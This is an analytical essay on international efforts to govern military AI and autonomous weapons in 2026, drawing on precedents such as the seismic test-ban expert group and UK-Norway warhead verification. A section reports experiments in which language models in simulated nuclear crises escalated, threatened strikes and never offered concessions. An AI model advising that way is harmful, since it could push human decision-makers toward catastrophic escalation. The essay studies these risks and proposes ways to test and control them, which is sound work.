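The biggest cut was a clause under which states "shall refrain" from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. So he removed the clause and left it for future negotiations. He did not say who had objected. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba,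 New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the removal. Norway's delegate described what remained as a "razor-thin landing zone" (United Nations, 2026).

More provisions were dropped in the final hours. Peru had praised a requirement to review the legality of systems after a significant modification. A week later, France listed such reviews among the missing elements, along with limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The American delegate said the group had needed more time on reviews of modified systems. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

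In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames the two countries for the dilution. He works for a group that wants a treaty, and the chair did not say who was responsible, but the two governments' stated positions are consistent with his account. Russia told the other parties that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Turkey was also sceptical. According to the United Nations, it joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

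The group adopted its report late on 4 September. All 128 parties had now agreed on a description of the weapons, after failing to do so for twelve years. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. The description therefore still refers to lethality, as the four powers had wished, though the chair explained that a system able to kill is covered however it is used.

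The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that the delegations that agreed on the wording also agree on what it means. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, and the final one covers components "operating together" with it. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari points out that a sensor in a large network may help find a target one day and play no part the next, so the new wording makes it hard to say in advance what belongs to the weapon. Delegations will probably argue about this again.

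Human Rights Watch was disappointed but still considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). I think the comparison with Montreux supports that view. A text that mostly restates existing law can draw in states that reject new law, and others can build on it later.

### The night of 20 November

The parties met again from 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference, to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. By midweek 98 states supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

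Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia disrupted the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights. Much of the bargaining then took place in private. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in dispute and "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate" |
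| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol, then without that presumption |
| Saturday, 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

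Russian diplomats reportedly said that they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. They also objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, although both words are in the CCW's full title. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Together, the two countries' objections removed the commitment to a treaty, the word "negotiate" and any indication of what the instrument should contain.

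The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and the parties will decide on its legal form afterwards. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Associated Press that the glass was half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The mandate still improves on the previous one, under which the experts wrote only "elements". But states can block it during drafting, when choosing the legal form and at adoption. The majority also made its concessions one after another on a single night, without getting a firm commitment in return. The 1983 mandate for Stockholm was much stronger because it stated what the measures had to achieve before anyone began to draft them.

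### A procedure for convening rivals

Consensus alone doesn't explain the disappointing result in Geneva, since the Stockholm conference used the same rule and ended with inspections on Soviet soil. The difference lies in what the rivals wanted and in how the conveners prepared. A middle power could take the following steps from these cases:

1. Ask first for agreement that a danger exists. Aiken's one-paragraph vote committed nobody to a remedy, but it gave him a reason to return the next year.
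2. Find out privately what each rival wants and would refuse. If only one of them wants a meeting, look for something to offer the other, as the West obtained human rights in exchange for borders.
3. Put one person in charge of one draft. In den Bosch came from a NATO country, yet Russia and China both praised his work. Delegates were amending a text compiled from their own proposals, so none of them could easily call it an American one.
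4. Leave the legal form open if necessary, but fix the purpose. The CCW's parties have now left both open.
5. Agree on the next meeting before closing this one, so that a weak text can be improved. The voluntary notices of 1975 became compulsory eleven years later.
6. Keep another forum available, and decide in advance when to use it.

This procedure worked under fairly narrow conditions. Both rivals had to see some benefit, and the limits could not apply to only one of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limited third countries, the limits agreed at Stockholm applied to both alliances, and hardly any were agreed at Montreux. The rivals also kept what they valued most, such as bombs stationed with allies or the freedom to hold naval exercises unannounced. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because the United States and Russia are being asked to limit weapons that both are developing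 and expect to need.

Verification also helped, because an exercise of 13,000 troops is visible. Each alliance could check the other's notices, which gave it some protection against cheating. The closest equivalent for military AI may be advance notice of large exercises with uncrewed aircraft near a rival's warning radars or missile bases. Satellites and radar could confirm much of what was announced without anyone disclosing software. States would have no similar way to check a promise about how a command system weighs its data, so a host would have to begin with something closer to Montreux, a shared statement of what states already accept.

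A host has less control over timing than over any other condition. Aiken needed three years to get a unanimous vote, and the treaty took seven more, while the neutral states had to wait for a new leadership in Moscow. Waiting does less harm if the draft is kept up to date, but it also helps a government that wants to delay. The states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could limit that delay by naming a date in 2028 after which they would negotiate through the General Assembly or on their own, as the landmine campaigners' allies did. Russia and the United States would then probably stay out, so the threat will be credible only if the other states are prepared to go ahead without them.

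## Whether technical skill gives middle powers influence

Sweden promoted technical work on detecting nuclear tests during years when the major powers would not negotiate. In 1976 it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, to design a network that could detect secret tests. The group worked for twenty years, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted much of its design. Sweden's effort is the strongest precedent for a state using expertise to shape rules for weapons it doesn't own.

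### Three trials of a detection network

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because scientists could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) traces the group to Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment. After an expert meeting in 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that scientists needed a standing group with a mandate from governments.

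The conference asked the group to specify a network of stations, a way to send data and centres to process it. It did not ask whether testing should be banned, so a government that wanted to keep testing could send scientists without conceding anything. The Soviet Union missed the first session in August 1976 but joined within a year.

By 1978 the experts had designed a system in which each station would send a short summary of every tremor it detected, giving the arrival time, strength and frequency of the waves. It would send the full recording only on request. Data centres would compare arrival times at several stations to work out where the tremor began. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked at the Norwegian seismology centre NORSAR, describes three global trials of this idea. Ringdal was the expert group's secretary throughout.

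| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 133 by the end |
| Data | Summaries | Summaries and full recordings | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |
| Result | Equipment and standards needed more work | One centre would work better than four | The treaty organisation took over the software |

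The 1991 trial ran for 42 days and exposed many faults. About a fifth of the 65,000 signals arrived late, and more than half matched no known event, according to the group's account to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. After fifteen years of meetings, the group still had not addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

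Governments negotiated the test ban from 1994 to 1996, while the third trial was starting. Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group. Negotiators drew heavily on the trial's stations when choosing the treaty's 50 main seismic stations. The monitoring network has since detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

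The group did not bring about the ban. Soviet experts were cautious until 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and negotiations began only after Moscow and Washington had stopped testing. The group may not have been necessary either. The other three technologies detect radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound, and very low-pitched sound in the air. Negotiators had little shared experience with them, yet agreed on networks for all three within about two years. But they modelled those networks partly on the seismic one, and they could argue about where to put stations instead of whether a monitoring network would work.

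### Norwegian expertise and American money

Norway's part in this work depended on the United States. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large array of seismometers in southeastern Norway, where the bedrock was well suited to recording Soviet tests. The agreement let Norway share the data openly, which mattered as much as the money. Norwegian scientists brought more than 100 papers to the group, and Soviet and Chinese experts came to see the instruments.

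The same array helped with a dispute between the superpowers. They had agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. In 1988 each country set off an explosion for the other to measure. The explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the one in Nevada and 6.9 for the one in Kazakhstan, because the old, stable rock under Kazakhstan carries the waves far more efficiently. NORSAR had found that another type of wave gave a better estimate of an explosion's size, and its result was consistent with Soviet compliance. Ringdal and colleagues recall no sign of controversy afterwards, though they are describing their own institution's success, and the two governments had also measured the explosions directly. Still, an American ally had used instruments paid for by the United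 States to publish evidence that favoured the Soviet Union.

Norwegian expertise influenced the design, but Norway could not afford everything the work required. It never offered to host a data centre, and the United States paid most of the cost, including about $30 million a year for the centre in Arlington.

### An offer that Washington did not want

The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, known as the Six-Nation Initiative, tried to use technical skill more directly. In October 1985 they asked Reagan and Gorbachev to stop nuclear testing for twelve months. They offered to help arrange third-party verification if that was the obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). At a meeting in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, they adopted a document on verification, which four of them sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1986). They proposed monitoring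 stations at the test sites, where their own experts would work alongside Americans and Russians.

Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests in 1985, a step that UNIDIR (2026) includes in a study of what one country can do alone. He also offered to open Soviet sites to inspectors if the United States stopped testing too. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that the White House welcomed inspections but refused to stop testing. Time noted that Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if verification could be worked out, and that the armed forces wanted to keep testing, partly for his missile defence programme. The six had offered to solve the verification problem, but it was not the main obstacle to a ban.

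The superpowers also found ways to check each other without the six. Reagan offered to let Soviet scientists monitor a test in Nevada in April 1986, as a step towards better verifying the existing 150-kiloton limit. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) records that in July the Soviet leadership backed an agreement between Soviet and American scientists to build seismic stations near both countries' test sites. In January 1988 the six were still asking for a test ban, now with the United Nations as monitor, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*.

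Sweden brought much the same expertise to both efforts. In Geneva it asked the superpowers to help solve a technical problem, which they could do without changing their policies, but as one of the six it asked Reagan for a decision he did not want to make.

### Checking a warhead without learning its secrets

In 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom began studying how an outsider can check a secret object, a problem closer to that of AI in command systems. An inspector who confirms that a country has dismantled a warhead must not learn how to build one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help countries without nuclear weapons make them.

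British and Norwegian laboratories built an "information barrier", a radiation detector in a closed box with simple electronics. The inspector places it beside a sealed container. A green light means the radiation fits agreed criteria for weapons plutonium, a red light means it doesn't, and the box reveals nothing else. The host has to be sure the box leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure nobody has rigged it, so the two countries designed it together. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British officials playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

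Norway was useful here partly because it had no nuclear weapons, since a verification method that satisfies only nuclear-armed states does not reassure anyone else. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a Norwegian-funded report by the London research group VERTIC, explored a standing group modelled on that of the seismologists. But expertise did not win over the largest nuclear powers. The United States and Russia both opposed the UN expert group on disarmament verification that Norway and Brazil proposed in 2025.

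### What five middle powers have and what they import

The table compares four American allies with Singapore, which has close defence ties with Washington but no alliance treaty.

| State | Public AI testing institute | Place in the chip industry | AI models of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Since 2024 | Samsung and SK Hynix made about four-fifths of the fast memory for AI chips in mid-2025 | LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage |
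| Netherlands | None; takes part through the EU | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | GPT-NL, a public project that began with €13.5 million |
| Japan | Since 2024 | Leads in light-sensitive chemicals for chips and in the machines that apply them | NTT, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI |
| Canada | Since 2024, with C$50 million over five years | Small | Cohere |
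| Singapore | Since 2024 | Makes about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older types | SEA-LION, some versions of which build on Alibaba's Qwen |

The institutes that test AI models are the closest parallel to the seismologists. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to an international network of these institutes, as do the United Kingdom and the United States, but China does not. Members have run joint trials in which several institutes test the same model and compare their results. But their work is civilian, and they can examine the strongest models before release only if the companies agree.

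Chips offer a different kind of power, because a supplier can refuse to sell. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Early in 2023 it reportedly agreed with Washington to restrict some older models too, and a few weeks later China endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague. The restrictions evidently did not keep China away, but there is no sign that they encouraged it to take part either. Using such power can also provoke retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the firm's chips, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

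All five also have military AI programmes. In 2024 South Korea opened a defence AI centre, Canada's defence ministry published an AI strategy, and Japan's published its first policy on AI. The Dutch have a defence AI strategy, and Singapore created a fourth armed service for digital operations in 2022. These programmes supply people who know how officers use AI tools, but they also tie governments to foreign suppliers. In 2025 NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven, so Dutch and Canadian officers there use American software whose workings the supplier controls.

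Middle powers depend just as heavily on American companies for civilian technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. South Korea makes memory chips but needs Nvidia's processors, and in October 2025 Nvidia promised the South Korean government and firms more than 260,000 of them. The US government can change the terms of such sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea buy advanced chips with few limits while capping sales to Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

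Norway's use of American-funded instruments suggests that a government can depend on foreign technology and still speak openly. But Norway had a written right to share its data. A defence ministry that rents an AI model or a targeting system may need the supplier's permission to publish how the technology fails.

Singapore's experience suggests that a state can convene AI talks without having the best technology. In April 2025 it gathered researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. Its own models are modest, and its main advantage was probably that both Chinese and American researchers were willing to go there. Spain hosted a REAIM summit and Mexico got its resolution through the UN, though neither has much of an AI industry. A state can evidently hold a summit or pass a resolution without advanced AI, but it needs expertise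 to run a technical group.

### A joint test on invented crises

Canada, Singapore and South Korea could invite experts from any interested state, including China and the United States, to test AI decision aids, which summarise reports for a commander and estimate whether an attack is under way. Researchers have already tested language models in simulated crises, but a group appointed by governments could agree on a method that their armed forces would recognise.

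The inputs would be 1,000 crisis files about two fictional countries, each containing invented sensor readings, intelligence reports, news items and diplomatic messages. The alarm would have a harmless cause in 950 files, such as a faulty sensor, an exercise or a satellite launch, and the attack would be real in the other 50. Experts from every participating country would write some of the files so that they did not all reflect one country's military habits. The group would keep some files unpublished so that developers could not train their models on them.

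The group could begin with models that anyone can download and run. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025 along with details of its training data, would suit participants who distrust American and Chinese products. Laboratories in several countries would then take the same measurements on identical copies of the models.

| Measurement | How the laboratories would obtain it |
|---|---|
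| False alarms and missed attacks | Compare the program's answer with the true cause in the file |
| Confidence | Check whether the program is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent sure |
| Fragility | Remove a sensor, add a forged report or reword a message, and see whether the answer changes |
| Effect on judgement | Ask officers to assess the same files with and without the program |
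| Time | Record how long officers take and how much of that time they spend checking the program's answer |

Suppose a program catches 48 of the 50 attacks and raises false alarms on 19 of the 950 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Of its 67 alarms, 72 per cent are correct. But attacks are much rarer in reality than in the test. If one file in 10,000 described a real attack, the same program would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught, so a commander who had seen only the 72 per cent figure would trust it far too much.

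The officers' results might matter even more. The program is wrong on 21 files. If officers misjudge those files 15 per cent of the time when working alone and 40 per cent of the time when using the program, the difference of 25 percentage points measures how much bad advice misleads them. A government could use that figure to decide how to train its staff, or whether to show them the program's estimate only after they have formed their own.

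The group would publish most of the files, the test method, a catalogue of failures and a standard form for reporting results. Armed forces could then apply the method to their secret systems in private. In the first round, laboratories would probably get different answers from the same files, as the four data centres did in 1991, and part of the group's work would be to find out why.

None of this would reveal the error rate of a real warning system. The group would not know what the sensors record, how sensitively operators set them or how often harmless events trigger them. Officers in an exercise also know that no missiles are coming. The invented files would contain only the kinds of deception and malfunction their writers had thought of.

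The sample would also be too small for nuclear warning. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless files, the laboratories would need to run it on about 30,000 such files without a single false alarm. Even that result would hold only for files of the same kind. The test could therefore rule out some programs as unfit for use without showing that the rest are safe.

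### Two objections

The seismologists could record underground explosions from abroad without permission because the waves cross borders, but software in a command post produces no signal that AI experts could record in the same way. The British and Norwegian work, which relied on the host's consent and protected the host's secrets, is therefore a closer model than the test ban.

A similar arrangement could partly work for software. A government could test a program in private and deposit its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later confirm that a file was the tested version without reading it. But the fingerprint would not prove that the command post used that file before or after the inspection. A joint group would have to rely on common measurements and voluntary reports, which could help a government that wants to avoid dangerous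 software but could not expose one that lies.

The other objection is that a state building military AI has an interest in weak rules. South Korea, the obvious example, faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, is among the ten largest arms exporters and wants to sell more advanced weapons. At the UN it opposed the paragraph on how AI can fail. Its domestic AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence.

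However, expertise on weapons usually comes from people who have worked for armed forces. The Swedish establishment that employed Dahlman and Israelsson had earlier done research for a Swedish atomic bomb. By 1976 Sweden had given up that option, so it had no tests of its own to protect. South Korea has no plan to give up military AI. It has an interest in knowing when its systems fail, especially those it buys from abroad, but as an exporter it may not want customers to know when the systems it sells fail.

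A joint group could limit this conflict through its rules. Members would declare their military programmes and suppliers, no laboratory would test its own country's products alone, and the reports would include dissenting results. The chair could come from a state with less to sell, such as Mexico or Austria. Both would be credible because they supported the UN's demand for human control over nuclear command, but they would need Korean, Canadian or Japanese engineers to turn that demand into something a laboratory can measure.

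## Whether to discuss nuclear command alone or military AI as a whole

Governments also disagree about what to discuss, and a joint laboratory could measure only what they had agreed on. Some want talks limited to the people and systems that decide on, order and carry out nuclear use. Others want to include the drones, surveillance software and planning tools of conventional forces, because these may be more likely to start a nuclear crisis. Pakistan criticised Mexico's resolution for leaving them out. A host has to choose before sending invitations, because the choice determines which officials should attend and which secrets they will want to protect.

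### The case for a single pledge

Talks on nuclear command alone would start from the principle that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have stated it in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Russia accepts the principle even though it voted against Mexico's text. Under a Russian paper quoted in *Messages from Moscow*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, the president takes the decision and the state "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment" over nuclear weapons.

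A joint pledge along these lines would not require anyone to change policy or define AI first. It would be short enough for leaders to approve at a summit, and parliaments and journalists could quote it back to them.

The pledge's weakness is that it forbids something few governments want to do. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He was more concerned about models that advise human strategists, which armed forces already use. But governments may find automation more tempting if warning times shrink, and a promise is easier to get before anyone has built such a system.

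### Where armed forces are putting AI

Supporters of a wide agenda can point to evidence that the Pentagon is focusing its AI work on non-nuclear uses. When Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 article in June 2026, they found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. But the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence and planning in Iran. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress on human control and called China's 2024 agreement with the United States a valuable first step.

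AI can be a low priority for the Pentagon as a whole and still be used in its nuclear command. Daryl Kimball quotes two heads of US Strategic Command in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). One said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. His predecessor said in October 2024 that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". If the same software serves both kinds of force, negotiators cannot separate nuclear command from other military uses of AI just by specifying which systems they mean.

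No public data allow a direct comparison of the two dangers. Ukraine's AI-enabled drones have already struck Russian bomber bases and a warning radar, whereas there is no publicly known case of AI inside a nuclear command system misleading anyone. Secrecy may explain part of that difference. Even so, Pakistan is probably right that a crisis could begin with military AI outside nuclear command. That doesn't mean talks should begin there, because states at war would have to discuss limits on tools they are using, and the parties in Geneva needed twelve years just to describe an autonomous weapon.

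Neither agenda clearly covers the danger that AI could change how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that this is how AI will matter most. A language model that summarises intelligence or compares options could have this effect without controlling any weapon.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied such advice by putting language models in invented crises. The table compares the two most relevant experiments of 2026, one by Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence* and one by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI.

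| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight, from American and Chinese developers |
| Task | Lead a fictional nuclear power against another model for up to 40 turns | Recommend one of a few options to a real state, in a single answer |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns | 151 scenarios in 9,514 versions, each put to every model five times: 380,560 answers |
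| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 95% of games; all-out war chosen once, and reached twice more through simulated accidents | Under 2% of answers on escalation, for every model |
| Nuclear threats | Threats of strategic attack in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model |

In Payne's games, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these involved some concession, and no model ever chose any of them. In 268 cases where a model made a nuclear move, its opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

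The two experiments count nuclear use differently, which may partly explain why their results seem to conflict. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides chose in every turn, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rules of Payne's games probably explain much of the remaining difference. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing well under those rules.

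Deadlines also mattered. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 lost all its games and seldom went beyond nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games and in most of them at least threatened a strategic strike. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. But a buyer who tested a model only in crises without deadlines could badly misjudge it.

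Jensen and colleagues found that the models often answered the same escalation question differently. All five answers to a question matched only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended nuclear use or a nuclear threat in some runs and something milder in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and it may not hold for other tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

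Neither experiment shows how a government using such a model would act. Payne's 21 games are too few for reliable statistics, and he gave the two fictional leaders personalities reminiscent of the early Cold War. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice format also left out options a cautious adviser might suggest first, such as consulting an ally, sending a private signal or asking for more information. In a small sample where the models could reject all the listed options, 14 of 24 answers on arms control did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, although they cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

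An AI program's failure to suggest concessions may be more dangerous than its readiness to use nuclear weapons, because an officer would notice if it recommended a nuclear strike but might not notice that it never recommended giving something up. A pledge limited to the launch decision addresses neither fault. The French, British and American promise of human control over actions critical to "informing" a decision comes closer to addressing them, so a host that wants a narrow agenda should start from that wording.

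### What the Lima statement leaves open

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control but did not define how it would work in practice, as Nikita Gryazin pointed out in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026).

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting at sea and one detects what may be a missile launch. An officer asks a language model to summarise the reports and rank the possible responses, and it ranks a nuclear threat first. The officer pastes the text into a briefing for the president, who has two minutes to think and approves the threat, then a strike. A person made both decisions, so the government has kept to the Lima statement. But the president did not know that a model had written the ranking, or that it might have ranked a milder option first if the officer had asked again.

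Gryazin sets out a minimum that would have helped. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and its level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Each of these conditions implies a procedure that a government could write down:

- Staff label any passage that a model wrote, and the label stays when someone copies the text into another document.
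- Officers run the model several times and report how far its answers differ.
- At least one team assesses the warning without the program and can explain the sensor data behind its view.
- The rules for a nuclear alert state what happens if the leader needs longer than the plan allows.

A government could publish rules like these without revealing how its radars work or where its forces are. Outsiders still could not tell whether officers followed the rules in a crisis. But allies and rivals could ask much better questions than whether a human is in the loop, and the armed forces would have definite rules to practise in exercises.

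### Rand's warning and the 2026 treaty conference

Many diplomats have wanted to discuss AI in existing nuclear forums. At a July 2024 meeting in Geneva to prepare for the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, delegates suggested that a shared interest in reducing the risks of AI might help governments cooperate even if they disagreed on almost everything else. Lindsay Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, thought that discussing AI in these forums could instead make cooperation harder.

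Rand's main worry was that governments would tie AI to older disputes. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States because, it said, it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine. A state might likewise refuse to discuss AI in command systems until its rivals gave up missiles that threatened its forces. The AI problem would then be as hard to solve as the missile problem. Rand also feared that vague talk about a revolutionary technology would feed an arms race. She preferred a separate group of experts that would start with a narrow technical subject, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and later pass its findings to the nuclear forums.

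The review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, and its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, included language on human control in his first draft. Many states supported the language, and several wanted it to refer specifically to decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". The third dropped this and mentioned only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. He places its removal in the final draft, one version later than Elbahtimy does.

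These events only partly support Rand. Russia objected to language close to its own stated policy, which suggests that it was not objecting to the principle itself. Its earlier argument at the UN, about the wider strategic balance, is the kind of link Rand had in mind. But no Russian demand for something in return appears in these accounts of the conference.

The conference failed for reasons other than AI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it, Iran refused, and Viet decided not to put the draft forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Even if Russia had accepted the AI wording, it would have been lost with the rest of the text. This is a stronger argument against such forums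 than Rand's, because it applies even when nobody deliberately links the issues.

Older disputes also took up delegates' time. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tried to save a paragraph on North Korea's weapons over Russia's objections. Delegates also argued about nuclear sharing, less than two months after France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) records that Viet removed both paragraphs on the last day. A determined majority could still win some arguments. Supporters of the nuclear test ban kept a call to ratify it in the final draft, although the United States had tried to remove such language. Human control had many supporters too, but they either fought less hard for it or met firmer resistance.

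The lost wording may still be useful. If Rauf is right that only Russia opposed it, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to tolerate a call for human control "at all times", even though three of the four had voted against Mexico's resolution six months earlier. A host could take the wording to a smaller meeting and invite India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty. The treaty's members do not begin preparing for their next review until 2028.

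A separate group would keep a quarrel over Iran from disrupting talks on the subject, but Russia could still veto decisions if the group also worked by consensus. Russia has that power in the autonomous weapons group, which Rand proposed as a model. Her advice to choose a narrow topic is therefore easier to follow than her advice on the forum.

### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 a private gathering in Italy issued a declaration that asked for much more than the diplomats in New York had discussed. The physicians' group IPPNW and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated the gathering, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) names Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament,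 as an organising partner. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, and the participants presented the declaration at Rome's City Hall on 16 July.

More than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) describes the signatories as Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) lists Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege among them. They signed as individuals, so the declaration does not commit any government.

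The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and says that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. It also asks nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, lengthen decision time, move away from launch on warning, improve crisis communications and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command. It asks them to carry out "fail-safe reviews" as well, to make their forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

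Other parts go well beyond military AI. The signatories call for the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period, a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without a way for humans to monitor and halt them. A campaign can combine these demands, but few governments active on military AI could sign on to all of them. An ally under American protection would object to supporting the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration would object to almost any international limit on AI.

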